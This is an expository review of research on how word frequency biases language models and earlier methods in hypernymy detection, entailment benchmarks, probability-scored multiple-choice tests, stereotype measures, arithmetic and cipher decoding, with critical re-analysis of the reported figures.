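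Vulić and colleagues' frequency score is one minus the ratio of the specific word's frequency to the general word's, so rarer members of a category score higher. If "animal" occurs 1,000 times, "dog" 800 times and "aardvark" 10 times, then "aardvark" scores 0.99 as an animal and "dog" only 0.2. They suggest that frequency helps because people mention typical members more often, but that would lower typical members' scores, so the correlation must come from something else. It may come from the reversed pairs in HyperLex, such as "animal" as a type of "mammal" (rated 1.25), which frequency can often identify.

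### Remembering that "animal" is usually the answer

Supervised methods typically join the embeddings of the two words in each labelled pair and train a classifier to detect hypernymy. These classifiers can score almost perfectly, but Levy and colleagues argued in 2015 that they learn which words are typical hypernyms instead of how two words are related. If "animal" is the second word in many positive training pairs, the classifier learns to accept almost any pair that ends in "animal". Levy and colleagues called this lexical memorisation.

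Shwartz and colleagues tested this by giving hyponyms the wrong hypernyms. They added 139 false pairs, such as "rifle" with "animal" and "salmon" with "weapon", to a BLESS test set. The best classifier labeled 121 of them as correct. Its average precision over its 100 top-ranked pairs, which is 1 if all of them are correct, fell from 0.995 to 0.575. The same score for an unsupervised measure that combines WeedsPrec with cosine similarity rose from 0.818 to 0.882.

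The models that Vulić and colleagues trained on HyperLex made similar mistakes. One scored "plant" 6.95 and "mammal" 7.14 as types of animal, while people rated them 0.13 and 10.0.

A common safeguard is a lexical split, in which no word appears in both the training and the test data. Levy and colleagues found that performance dropped sharply under such a split, but Shwartz and colleagues found no dramatic drop. They attribute the difference to the earlier study's smaller training sets. They also suggest that classifiers learn regions of the vector space where typical hypernyms lie, so a classifier trained on "device" will also accept "appliance". If so, false pairs like "rifle" and "animal" can reveal the problem, but a lexical split can't, because the new test words lie in regions the classifier has already learned.

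### Other evidence in the text, and language models

Text contains better evidence of direction than word counts. In a phrase like "animals such as cats", the grammar shows which word is more general. *Hearst Patterns Revisited* (Roller, Kiela and Nickel, 2018) collected about 4.5 million matches for patterns of this kind. The raw counts got the direction right on only 46% of BLESS pairs, because many pairs never occurred in a pattern. After SVD filled the gaps using similar words, accuracy rose to 96%, compared with 63% for WeedsPrec, 64% for invCL and 75% for SLQS. If frequency was right on about 62% of the pairs, as in the other study, the pattern method must have been right on roughly nine in ten of the pairs where frequency failed.

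Patterns also have a frequency bias. Roller and colleagues note that "France" turns up with "country" more often than with "republic" partly because "country" is the more common word. This may not hurt for graded membership, since their raw pattern counts correlated with the HyperLex noun ratings at 0.62, compared with 0.60 for a version corrected for frequency. This fits the idea that people mention typical members more often, at least when the mention also names the category.

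Kiela, Rimell and colleagues, in *Exploiting Image Generality for Lexical Entailment Detection*, used images instead of word counts. They judged how general a word is from how much its pictures vary, since a search for "animal" returns a more varied set than a search for "owl". *Hierarchical Embeddings for Hypernymy Detection and Directionality* (Nguyen, Köper and colleagues, 2017) reports 88% on BLESS for this method and 92% for its own embeddings, which were trained on WordNet's hypernym pairs. Nguyen and colleagues excluded the test pairs from training but not the individual words, so their model could have learned which words are usually hypernyms.

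Researchers can now ask a language model directly whether one thing is a kind of another. One prompt in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) contains questions such as "Is a dog a kind of animal?", and *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models* (2026) uses text-only questions to check that two small Qwen3 models know basic hypernyms before testing them on images. Word frequency is worth controlling for in such questions too, since Cheng and colleagues found that language models can learn to use it as a stand-in for generality when judging whether one sentence entails another. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) controls for word frequency, but it tests grammar.

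To control for frequency, a hypernymy test would need pairs in which the specific word is more common, such as "beer" and "beverage", and would need to ask about each pair in both directions. The four worked examples in the 2026 prompt include two false statements, that a car is a kind of fruit and that a chair is a kind of vehicle. A model can reject both because the words are unrelated, without knowing which is more general. To answer no to "Is a beverage a kind of beer?", it has to know which word is more general, and a model that chose the more frequent word as the hypernym would wrongly answer yes.

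## Inference models that follow predicate frequency

Language models also have to compare general and specific words inside whole sentences. In natural language inference, a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. "She strolled to the shop" entails "she went to the shop", because strolling is a way of going. The reverse doesn't hold, since she could have driven. Language models tend to answer "entails" more often when the hypothesis has the more frequent verb, which happens to be right in this case.

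### Why entailments tend to run towards common verbs

General verbs, like general nouns, fit more situations than specific ones. A person who strolls, drives or cycles to the shop has also gone there, so the entailed predicate (the part of a sentence that states an action or relation, such as "went to") can be used in more situations. The same reasoning applies to some pairs of verbs where one isn't a more general version of the other. Buying a company entails owning it, at least for a while, but people also come to own companies by founding or inheriting them.

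Word counts measure what people write, though, and people don't write everything that is true. "Ingest" is more general than "eat", since people also ingest pills and drinks, but "eat" is far more common. "She ate the apple" therefore entails "she ingested the apple", but "she ingested the pill" doesn't entail "she ate the pill". A system that treated the more frequent verb as the more general one would get both directions wrong.

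### A benchmark made of directions

In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023), McKenna, Li and colleagues tested three large models, LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B. They used 1,784 questions from the Levy/Holt data, in which the premise and the hypothesis each have one predicate and the same two names. They kept only pairs in which one predicate entails the other but not the reverse. The questions include both directions of each pair, so half the correct answers are "entails". Noticing that two predicates are related doesn't help, because they are equally related in either order. The model has to work out which predicate entails the other, much as it does when picking the more general of two nouns.

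To see how well frequency predicts the direction, McKenna and colleagues looked up each predicate in Google's counts from books published between 1950 and 2019, since they couldn't count words in the models' own training text. They counted all forms of a word together. The hypothesis's predicate counted as more frequent if it occurred at least five times as often as the premise's, and as less frequent if it occurred at most a fifth as often. They left out everything in between.

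The paper gives two sets of counts for the remaining questions. In the main text, frequency predicts the correct answer on 1,134 and a wrong answer on 298. In an appendix, the counts are 972 and 220, which means that the discarded middle made up a third of the data. With either set, frequency predicts the correct answer about four times in five when the difference in frequency is large.

A baseline using only word frequency, and guessing on the discarded questions, would answer 71% to 73% of the whole set correctly. That is more than LLaMA (about 67%) and GPT-3.5 (about 68%), and slightly less than PaLM (about 74%), with the models' accuracy calculated from their precision and recall.

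Frequency is much less useful on RTE-1, an older benchmark with longer and more varied sentences. It matched the correct answer on 286 questions (54%) and conflicted with it on 247 (46%).

### Premises chosen at random

To test whether the models use frequency, McKenna and colleagues replaced each premise's predicate with a random one that suited the same kinds of names. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas", which entails that he is a politician from Texas, became "George Bush resided in Texas", which does not. Nearly every "entails" answer to a random premise is wrong, so any pattern in those answers describes the models' errors.

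One pattern came from what the models had memorised. They were about twice as likely to label a random premise as entailing a hypothesis if they labelled that hypothesis true when tested on it separately. The models seemed to use names to retrieve what they had memorised. When the researchers replaced the names with other real names, which leaves the correct answers unchanged, the share of true entailments that GPT-3.5 identified fell from 92.3% to 66.5% with rarely mentioned names and to 55.3% with often mentioned ones. Instructing GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true hardly helped.

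McKenna and colleagues replaced the names with placeholders such as "location X" and "food Y" to separate the effect of memory from that of predicate frequency. GPT-3.5 then judged only two of the hypotheses to be true. The table shows the percentage of random-premise questions that each model answered with "entails".

| | Names: believed | Names: not believed | Names: frequent hypothesis | Names: rare hypothesis | Placeholders: frequent hypothesis | Placeholders: rare hypothesis |
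| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-65B | 39.7 | 20.7 | 32.2 | 28.4 | 26.9 | 18.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 41.3 | 18.8 | 40.8 | 29.6 | 23.8 | 14.0 |
| PaLM-540B | 39.9 | 19.9 | 31.4 | 24.9 | 11.5 | 5.8 |

Here a hypothesis is "frequent" if its predicate is at least five times more frequent than the premise's, and "rare" if it is at least five times less frequent. Without names, the models made about half as many errors, but were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to make them when the hypothesis was frequent.

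McKenna and colleagues concluded that models fall back on frequency when they have no relevant memory, but this conclusion depends on comparing ratios. In percentage points, the effect of frequency grew only for LLaMA, from 3.8 to 8.9. It shrank slightly for GPT-3.5, from 11.2 to 9.8, and for PaLM, from 6.5 to 5.7. The models may have used frequency about as much as before, while fewer memory errors obscured its effect.

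Random premises also have a weakness. According to *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025), McKenna's team checked a number of the random pairs by hand and found that 9.6% were real entailments. A general hypothesis is easier to entail by accident than a specific one, so the accidental entailments probably include disproportionately many frequent hypotheses. McKenna and colleagues counted 853 questions with a frequent hypothesis and 550 with a rare one. If all the accidental entailments were among the 853, they would make up about 16% of that group, more than any gap in the table. That is an extreme case, but even a moderate imbalance could explain much of PaLM's 5.7 points.

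### Questions that fit and oppose the pattern

McKenna and colleagues also split the original questions by whether frequency gives the right answer, and compared scores on the two groups. Each answer has a confidence score, so one can accept "entails" only when the confidence is above a chosen threshold. Each threshold gives a precision and a recall, and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC) summarises the results across thresholds. They rescaled this area so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect system scores 100.

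| | Names: fits frequency | Names: opposes it | Placeholders: fits frequency | Placeholders: opposes it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-65B | 41.4 | 34.3 | 53.1 | 37.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.6 | 41.0 | 52.2 | 36.2 |
| PaLM-540B | 62.3 | 51.7 | 58.2 | 44.8 |

All three models did worse when frequency favored the wrong answer, and replacing the names widened the gap. But they still did far better on those questions than a model that relied on frequency alone, which would do worse than guessing. Memory had a much larger effect than frequency. On questions where a model's belief about the hypothesis gave the wrong answer, LLaMA scored 8.1 and GPT-3.5 scored 10.8, compared with 65.5 and 85.0 where it gave the right one.

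GPT-4 showed a small gap in the same direction, with an F1 score of 74.6 on the fitting questions and 69.7 on the opposing ones. McKenna and colleagues used F1 because GPT-4 gave no confidence scores. Always answering "entails" would give an F1 score of 66.7.

Comparisons of this kind can exaggerate a model's reliance on frequency, because most questions with wrong gold labels end up in the smaller group. Suppose frequency predicts the correct answer to 900 of 1,000 questions, and annotators mislabel 50 at random, 45 of the 900 and five of the other 100. The 45 appear to oppose frequency, and the five appear to fit it. The opposing group then has 140 questions, 45 of them mislabelled, and the fitting group has 860, five of them mislabelled. A perfect system would score 68% on the opposing questions and 99% on the fitting ones without using frequency.

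### What fine-tuning teaches

Cheng and colleagues, whose comparison of WordNet verbs showed that general ones are more frequent, asked in the same paper whether further training on inference data makes models rely more on frequency. They took word frequencies from *wordfreq*, a library that combines counts from several kinds of text, and averaged the frequencies of the verbs in each statement. Their measure of bias is the hypothesis's average minus the premise's:

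Bias(hypothesis, premise) = Freq(hypothesis) − Freq(premise)

These are plain frequencies multiplied by 1,000, not logarithms. The table gives the averages for four datasets.

| | Entailed: premise | Entailed: hypothesis | Not entailed: premise | Not entailed: hypothesis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entailment graphs | 36.05 | 209.1 | 109.35 | 32.84 |
| Levy/Holt | 9.97 | 24.29 | 8.38 | 6.53 |
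| RTE | 60.89 | 62.24 | 73.01 | 60.09 |
| MNLI | 69.30 | 72.71 | 69.10 | 65.80 |

In every dataset, the hypothesis has the higher average frequency when the answer is "entails" and the lower one when it isn't. The differences are large in the entailment graphs and small in RTE and MNLI, whose sentences are longer. These averages can't show how often frequency gives the right answer, but McKenna's counts can. The counts also suggest that the pattern is strong in Levy/Holt and weak in RTE.

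The entailment graphs are a training set that Cheng, Li and colleagues built automatically. They extracted predicates from news articles about the same events, scored how well one predicate's pairs of names overlapped with another's, and filled in random names to make 11,000 examples, such as "Steve Jobs was assassinated in London" paired with "Steve Jobs died in London". The random names stop a model from answering from memory. But the overlap score comes from Weeds and Weir, whose work also produced WeedsPrec, the measure that gave nearly the same results as frequency on pairs of nouns. If the overlap score has a similar bias, frequency affected which examples counted as entailments, which would explain why this dataset has the largest frequency gap.

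Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned four models on the graphs and tested them on Levy/Holt, split by which predicate was more frequent. Guessing would score about 50 on their AUC scale.

| | Fits, before | Opposes, before | Gap | Fits, after | Opposes, after | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 74.0 | 61.7 | 12.3 | 85.2 | 62.5 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-8B | 73.5 | 65.0 | 8.5 | 80.8 | 62.2 | 18.6 |
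| Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 57.2 | 8.1 | 83.6 | 58.8 | 24.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 84.3 | 70.6 | 13.7 | 85.3 | 69.7 | 15.6 |

The gap widened for all four models after fine-tuning. Mislabelled questions could account for some of the original gap, but they are less likely to explain the increase, since the questions stayed the same. The three smaller models gained between 7 and 18 points on the fitting questions, while no model gained even 2 points on the opposing ones. A model that had become better at inference should have improved on both.

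Cheng and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning strengthens inference towards frequent predicates and weakens it in the other direction. The results for the entailment graphs support only the first claim well, because scores on the opposing questions fell for two models and rose for the other two. The results for RTE and MNLI support the second claim better. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-8B on either dataset changed their scores on the fitting questions by at most two points, but lowered their scores on the opposing questions by about 3 to 4 points.

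They also compared the average frequencies in questions the models got right and wrong. When Llama-3-8B recognised a true entailment, the hypothesis's average was 48.6 higher than the premise's, compared with only 7.4 higher when it missed one. After fine-tuning on the graphs, the difference was 51.4 for the entailments it recognised and −45.7 for those it missed. For DeepSeek-8B, the two differences were nearly equal before fine-tuning (45.6 and 44.3) but far apart afterwards (64.1 and −10.1). These numbers are less reliable than the scores, because they don't match the Levy/Holt row in the dataset table. The average for all entailed hypotheses must lie between the averages for those the model recognised and those it missed, which are 65.8 and 52.6 for DeepSeek-8B, but the dataset table gives 24.29. The two tables must describe different questions or use different scales.

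Researchers could settle what the models learn by fine-tuning them on data in which entailments run towards rare verbs as often as towards common ones. If the gap still widened, the cause would have to be something other than the frequency pattern in the training data.

### A shortcut or a reasonable clue

Cheng and colleagues attribute the benefit of learning frequency to its connection with generality, since many entailments replace a specific verb with a more general one.

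They tested part of this explanation by looking for WordNet's specific and general verbs in the two datasets that have clearly marked predicates. In Levy/Holt, when the answer was "entails", the hypothesis had the general verb 92 times and the specific one 65 times. When the answer wasn't "entails", it had the general verb 56 times and the specific one 101 times. Generality by this measure agrees with the answer in 193 of 314 cases, or 61%, compared with roughly 80% for frequency on McKenna's clear-cut questions. The two figures cover different questions, and WordNet may have linked the verbs through senses they don't have in these sentences. Still, the counts are consistent with frequency predicting some entailments that WordNet's generality doesn't capture, such as the step from buying to owning.

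If frequency is a real clue to generality, a model may be right to use it. Suppose frequency favours one direction with odds of 4 to 1, as in Levy/Holt, and a model's uncertain knowledge of the two verbs favours the opposite direction with odds of 3 to 1. If the two are independent evidence, the combined odds are 4 to 3 in favour of the direction frequency suggests. Following frequency is then more likely to be correct, even though it produces more errors on the questions that oppose it. Even a model that weighed all its evidence correctly should therefore be expected to do better on questions that fit frequency than on questions that oppose it.

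*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes a similar conflict for choices between two entities or actions. The model's prior for each option comes from how often that option occurred in the training text, both alone and together with the task. A "shortcut key", in the paper's terminology, is an option that this prior favours when the evidence in the prompt favours the other.

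There is reason to doubt that frequency is a legitimate clue in these benchmarks. It can suggest which of two related predicates is more general, but it is a poor guide to whether they are related. When a premise has been chosen at random, a frequent hypothesis is only slightly more likely to follow from it, so a model that often answers "entails" is relying on frequency where it hardly helps. The random-premise results are better evidence that models misuse frequency than the comparison of fitting and opposing questions, provided that accidental entailments don't explain those results.

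The frequency clue is also stronger in some datasets than in others. Its odds are about 4 to 1 in Levy/Holt, but were closer to 7 to 6 in RTE-1. At 7 to 6, the model should follow the verbs if their evidence is still 3 to 1. A model that learned from the entailment graphs to rely on frequency would give it too much weight in ordinary sentences, and a high score on Levy/Holt would not reveal the mistake.

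### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, might rely less on frequency. Nobody seems to have tested this directly on the reasoning models of 2026. The closest case is DeepSeek-8B, a Llama model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Before fine-tuning, its gap of 8.5 points was smaller than Llama-3-8B's 12.3, but Mistral-7B had a gap of 8.1 without such training. The examples in the prompt also gave the answer before the explanation, so the test may not have let the model reason before answering.

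Written reasoning reduces models' reliance on memorised facts. Cheng, Li and colleagues measured this reliance on random premises by taking the percentage of "entails" answers for hypotheses a model believed and subtracting the percentage for the rest. Prompting models to reason step by step lowered the difference from 26.0 to 15.1 for DeepSeek-8B and from 23.1 to 13.9 for Llama-3-8B. Fine-tuning on the entailment graphs lowered it further, to 7.6 and 6.0. The same kind of fine-tuning widened both models' frequency gaps by about 10 points, so it would have looked like a clear improvement if only reliance on memorised facts had been tested.

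Comparisons of entities also provide indirect evidence. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2026) found that models often choose the more popular entity even when their own numerical knowledge points to the other. For smaller models, a simple statistical model given only surface cues (popularity, order of mention and how often words occur together) predicted the choices better than the models' numerical estimates did. Step-by-step reasoning made models of every size rely more on the numbers. Verbs have no such number to retrieve, so a model would have to reason from their meanings.

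*Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) comes closer to inference between sentences. When formal logic and everyday interpretation gave different answers, reasoning models tended to follow formal logic, while other models tended to follow the everyday interpretation. A preference for strict validity might help a model classify "she ate the apple" as entailing "she ingested the apple", despite the unusual wording. The model would also have to treat "ingest" as the more general verb.

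## Tests scored by language-model probability

In the inference tests, frequency gave models a hint about which verb was more general. Frequency can also affect a score when it is unrelated to the right answer. Researchers often test a language model by computing the probability it gives to each candidate answer as a continuation of the question, and counting the most probable candidate as the model's choice. A candidate with common wording then has an advantage whatever the question is.

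### Why common wordings win

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. The probability of an answer y after a question x is a product with one factor for each token of the answer:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

A phrase's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so long phrases and those with rare, hard-to-predict words score badly. Many tests use the average log probability per token instead, which mainly compensates for length.

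Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Surface Form Competition* that answers also lose probability to other wordings of the same idea. One of their examples asks what someone who wants to submerge himself in water should use. The options include "whirlpool bath" and "puddle" but not "bathtub". The probabilities of all possible continuations add up to 1, so any probability the model gives to "bathtub" is unavailable to "whirlpool bath". Suppose it gives 0.50 to "bathtub", 0.03 to "puddle" and 0.02 to "whirlpool bath". The test then counts "puddle" as the model's answer, although the model puts most of its probability on baths.

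*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures this competition by adding up the probability of each option's unlisted synonyms, which comes to 0.50 in the bath example. According to the paper, competition can't change the answer if the total probability of all unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the two leading options. If two options have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, at most 0.1 is left over, which is less than the gap of 0.3. In the bath example, about 0.95 is left over and the gap is 0.01, so the condition isn't met.

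### Correcting for the wording

Holtzman and colleagues corrected for common wordings by comparing each answer's probability after the question with its probability after a short neutral prompt from the same domain, such as "because" or "the answer is:".

Score(y) = log P(y | question) − log P(y | domain)

This is pointwise mutual information again, with the neutral prompt supplying the prior probability. Two invented candidates show how it can reverse a ranking:

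| Candidate | After the question | Prior | Ratio | Score (natural log) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.008 | 0.001 | 8 | 2.08 |

Answer A has the higher raw probability, but adding the question only doubled it. Adding the question made answer B eight times as likely, so B scores higher after the correction.

Whether B is the better answer depends on why its prior was low. An answer's probability is the probability of its idea multiplied by the share of that probability that goes to its particular wording. If the question doesn't change that share, the correction cancels it, as intended, and leaves P(idea | question) / P(idea | domain). The correction therefore also divides out the idea's prior plausibility. If A is an everyday event, B is a rare one, and each has only one natural wording, the raw ranking was right.

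The results for the largest GPT-3 model show both effects. The table gives percentages of correct answers. "Prior alone" means choosing the answer most probable after the neutral prompt, without using the question.

| | Guessing | Prior alone | Raw probability | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenBookQA | 25 | 10.6 | 33.2 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 16.3 | 61.0 | 66.7 |
| ARC Challenge | about 25 | 22.6 | 40.2 | 45.5 |
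| COPA | 50 | 56.0 | 85.2 | 89.2 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 43.5 | 57.6 | 53.5 |
| ARC Easy | about 25 | 36.2 | 73.5 | 63.3 |

In OpenBookQA, the answer with the most common wording is usually wrong, and the correction adds 25 points. In HellaSwag and ARC Easy, the prior alone does much better than guessing, and the correction lowers the score. Some of the lost points may have come from this shortcut rather than from an ability to answer the questions. Holtzman and colleagues found many stock phrases among the answers in ARC Easy. HellaSwag's wrong endings were generated by GPT-2, an earlier model, and are often odd even without the context. COPA fits the pattern less well, since its prior helped slightly and the correction still added four points. Across eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3, the corrected score was the best or tied for best on 63% to 87% of the datasets.

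To test their explanation, Holtzman and colleagues reversed COPA's questions. One question asks whether a bar closed because "it was crowded" or because "it was 3 AM". In the reversed version, each reason comes first, and the score is the probability the model then gives to the statement that the bar closed. The scored words are the same for both options, so neither gains an advantage from its wording. In the original order, GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, making the first about 55 times as probable even though the two reasons are nearly identical. In the reversed order, the score was about −12 for both.

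The accuracy figures support the explanation less well. Reversing the questions raised raw accuracy by only 0.7 points on average across the eight models, while the correction raised it by 2.9. For the largest model, reversal lowered accuracy from 85.2% to 83.6%. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the reversed sentences are less natural. If so, the experiment can't show how much of the correction's benefit comes from removing competition.

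### Stereotypes and common words

A preference for common words can also look like prejudice. StereoSet tests models on sentences about a group of people, each with a gap that can be filled by a word that fits a stereotype or one that contradicts it. The bias score is the percentage of sentences for which the model assigns the stereotypical word a higher probability, and 50% counts as unbiased. But if "lazy" is more common than "diligent", a model may assign it a higher probability for every group.

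Pikuliak, Beňová and Bachratý (2023), in *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures*, tested whether word frequency predicts the probabilities assigned by RoBERTa, a model trained to fill gaps in text. For each sentence, they subtracted the log probability of the anti-stereotypical word from that of the stereotypical one, and compared the result with the same difference in log frequency in Google Books. The correlations were 0.41 for gender, 0.36 for race and 0.28 for profession, so relative frequency accounts for between 8% and 17% of the variation in the log probability differences.

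Their control group captures any general preference for a word, whatever its cause. They swapped men and women in the gender sentences and replaced each race or profession with ten others chosen at random. The model's preferences hardly changed, with correlations between the original and control sentences of 0.95 for gender, 0.92 for race and 0.88 for profession.

For gender, the model preferred the stereotypical word in 71% of the original sentences and 64% of the swapped ones. For race, the figures were 61% and 58%. If 50% is neutral, about two-thirds of the apparent gender bias and nearly three-quarters of the apparent racial bias also appeared when the sentences were about other groups. Some of the randomly chosen groups may be subject to the same stereotype, which would make the scores for the swapped sentences too high.

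The original scores were still consistently higher, so there may be a real bias that StereoSet measures badly. Subtracting the control score from the original cancels the model's general preference for a word, much as Holtzman's correction cancels the prior. Gender-bias measures based on word embeddings need a similar check, since they scored frequent words as male-biased even in shuffled text.

### Arithmetic with common and rare numbers

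A model may also do a task better with material that was common in its training text, an effect that wording can't explain. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested this with arithmetic in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*. They used GPT-J-6B, a model with six billion parameters (the values that training adjusts), because its training text was public and they could count how often each number occurred in it.

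In the multiplication and addition questions, the first number was below 100 and the second was between 1 and 50. Razeghi and colleagues sorted the first numbers by frequency and subtracted accuracy on the rarest tenth from accuracy on the most common tenth. For conversions between units of time, they counted how often the number and unit occurred near each other. The table shows results for prompts with eight solved examples.

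| Task | Accuracy (%) | Gap between common and rare (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiplication | 42.9 | 74.6 |
| Addition | 89.6 | 16.3 |
| Years to months | 45.4 | 55.0 |
| Decades to years | 99.6 | 0.0 |

The gap for multiplication is very large, but smaller numbers are generally both more common and easier to multiply. For example, 7 × 8 takes one remembered product, while 87 × 8 takes two and a carry. Comparing numbers of similar size is more informative, and GPT-J's accuracy still differed by more than 20 points between questions with 24 and questions with 23. Razeghi and colleagues made no causal claim and said they might have missed confounds.

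A test made up of common numbers can overstate how well a model multiplies in general. Frequency is not a shortcut here in the same sense as in the hypernymy tests, because knowing that 24 is a common number doesn't help anyone work out 24 × 18.

### Ciphers, acronyms and backwards sentences

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted effects of this kind from how language models learn. A model trained to predict the next word of internet text should do better on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones, and better when the right answer is probable text. By Bayes' rule, the most probable output for an input is the one that maximises P(input | output) × P(output). If the task's rules allow only one output, its prior probability, P(output), should not matter. But if the model has some uncertainty about how the rules apply, several outputs will remain possible,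 and their prior probabilities will help determine which one it produces.

Shift ciphers are a good test because the same procedure decodes all of them: moving each letter back by a fixed number of places in the alphabet. People often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers on internet forums, and it is about 60 times as common in web text as a shift of 2. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and about half with a shift of 13, the three most common shifts. It decoded less than 3% with any other shift, although the prompt always named the shift and gave an example.

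McCoy and colleagues found similar differences in other tasks. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy. In the last four rows, the task stays the same and only the probability of the correct output changes.

| Task | Common or probable | Accuracy (%) | Rare or improbable | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forming acronyms | First letters | 76 | Second letters | 3 |
| Calculating | 9/5 x + 32 | 33 | 7/5 x + 31 | 0 |
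| Sorting words | Alphabetical | 80 | Reverse alphabetical | 32 |
| Decoding a shift of 13 | News sentence | 51 | Scrambled words | 13 |
| Reversing a list of words | News sentence | 97 | Scrambled words | 53 |
| Decoding Pig Latin | News sentence | 83 | Scrambled words | 28 |
| Moving articles | News sentence | 83 | Scrambled words | 2 |

The first formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so worked examples of it are common. GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in ascending and descending order (82% and 80%), and those two orders are mentioned about equally often in web text. This suggests that reverse alphabetical order may not simply be harder.

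A counting task separated frequency from size better than the multiplication test did. McCoy and colleagues compared common numbers with much less common neighbours of the same average size. The models counted much more accurately when the right answer was a common number. In one example, GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters but also answered "30" when there were 29.

The choice of items can therefore change the result greatly. A test that used only the shift of 13 would have given GPT-4 a score of about 51%, while the average over all 25 shifts is between 8% and 11%. McCoy and colleagues claimed only that rare cases are harder for language models, not impossible. They used simple prompts without step-by-step reasoning.

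### How later models do on these tests

The arithmetic results and GPT-4's cipher scores are now out of date. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the earlier tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On the standard tests, the model did about as well on rare versions of tasks as on common ones, scoring 100% on first-letter acronyms and 99.9% on second-letter ones. The difference returned when the tasks were harder, such as sorting words that all began with "i".

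The probability of the output still affected o1-preview's accuracy. On shift ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. Both figures were far above GPT-4's, but the gap between them was no smaller, at 45 points compared with GPT-4's 38. o1-preview also used more tokens on some rare tasks than on common ones, even when its accuracy was the same. Token counts can therefore reveal differences in difficulty after accuracy has reached its ceiling.

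More recently, *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested models on all 25 shifts with step-by-step prompts. GPT-4o decoded 79.5% of the words, and o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, decoded 98.4% at its highest setting. The rare shifts that GPT-4 had failed on now caused little difficulty. These results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because each item was a single seven-letter word instead of a sentence. All the words were also probable under GPT-2, so the test can't show whether o3-mini still does worse on improbable outputs. With a different prompt, o3-mini's score fell to 24.6%, largely because it gave its answers in the wrong format.

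No one seems to have published a repeat of the full set of cipher and arithmetic tests on the leading models of late 2026. Multiplying two-digit numbers is too easy to distinguish these models, so testing whether any effect of frequency remains would require harder tasks with improbable answers.

### Missing skill or uneven skill

A model that does better on common material may be using frequency in place of the skill, or it may have the skill but have learned it better on common material. We can't tell which from accuracy alone, since both explanations predict more errors on rare items.

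The errors are more informative, because a model that falls back on frequency should give wrong answers that are more common than the right ones. McCoy and colleagues changed one word in each of their news sentences to something grammatical but unlikely, so that a bridge "of their own" became a bridge "of their owl". When decoding these sentences with a shift of 13, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 restored the likely word more often than they produced the correct one. GPT-4's answers for this shift were still usually close to the right text, needing an average of 3.4 single-character edits to correct. It could do much of the decoding, and used probability to settle doubtful words. With a shift of 10, the average was 68.4 edits. GPT-4 sometimes answered with a famous quotation, including the start of "To be or not to be", which suggests that it was hardly using the coded message.

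Test items with no right answer can separate a model's preferences from its skill. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) asked three small Gemma and Llama models which shift had produced a string of random letters. Every shift was equally plausible, but all the models preferred some shifts to others. One Gemma model strongly favoured a single shift, perhaps because Julius Caesar's cipher used a shift of 3. The test doesn't measure how much these preferences would affect the models' answers if the letters contained evidence about the shift.

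Better instructions can reveal a skill that a model wasn't using. Chen and colleagues had models study three cipher questions without answers and write their own instructions. Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 30.4% to 57.6%, and GPT-4o's from 79.5% to 84.8%, though GPT-4o mini's fell. The largest models in each family generally gained more on the less common shifts. Because the models wrote the instructions themselves and the instructions contained no answers, these gains are evidence that the models already had some ability on rare shifts.

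The most direct test is to change the frequencies in the training text. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, trained small models to answer questions such as which of two countries is larger. Mentions of a country correlate with its area at 0.62 (both on logarithmic scales), so a model can often answer correctly by choosing the country mentioned more often. At many points during training, they fitted a regression that predicted the model's choices from how often each country had appeared in training so far, which country the question named first, and the true areas. They then removed each predictor in turn to see how much worse the regression's predictions became.

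The models first chose the more frequent country, then favoured the one in a particular position, and finally, if the text contained enough examples of the task, compared the areas. When Chan and colleagues selected text that mentioned all the countries about equally often, the frequency phase became much weaker and the models learned to compare areas sooner. This is good evidence that uneven frequencies cause the early shortcut, but selecting the text also changed its subject matter, which could have contributed to the result.

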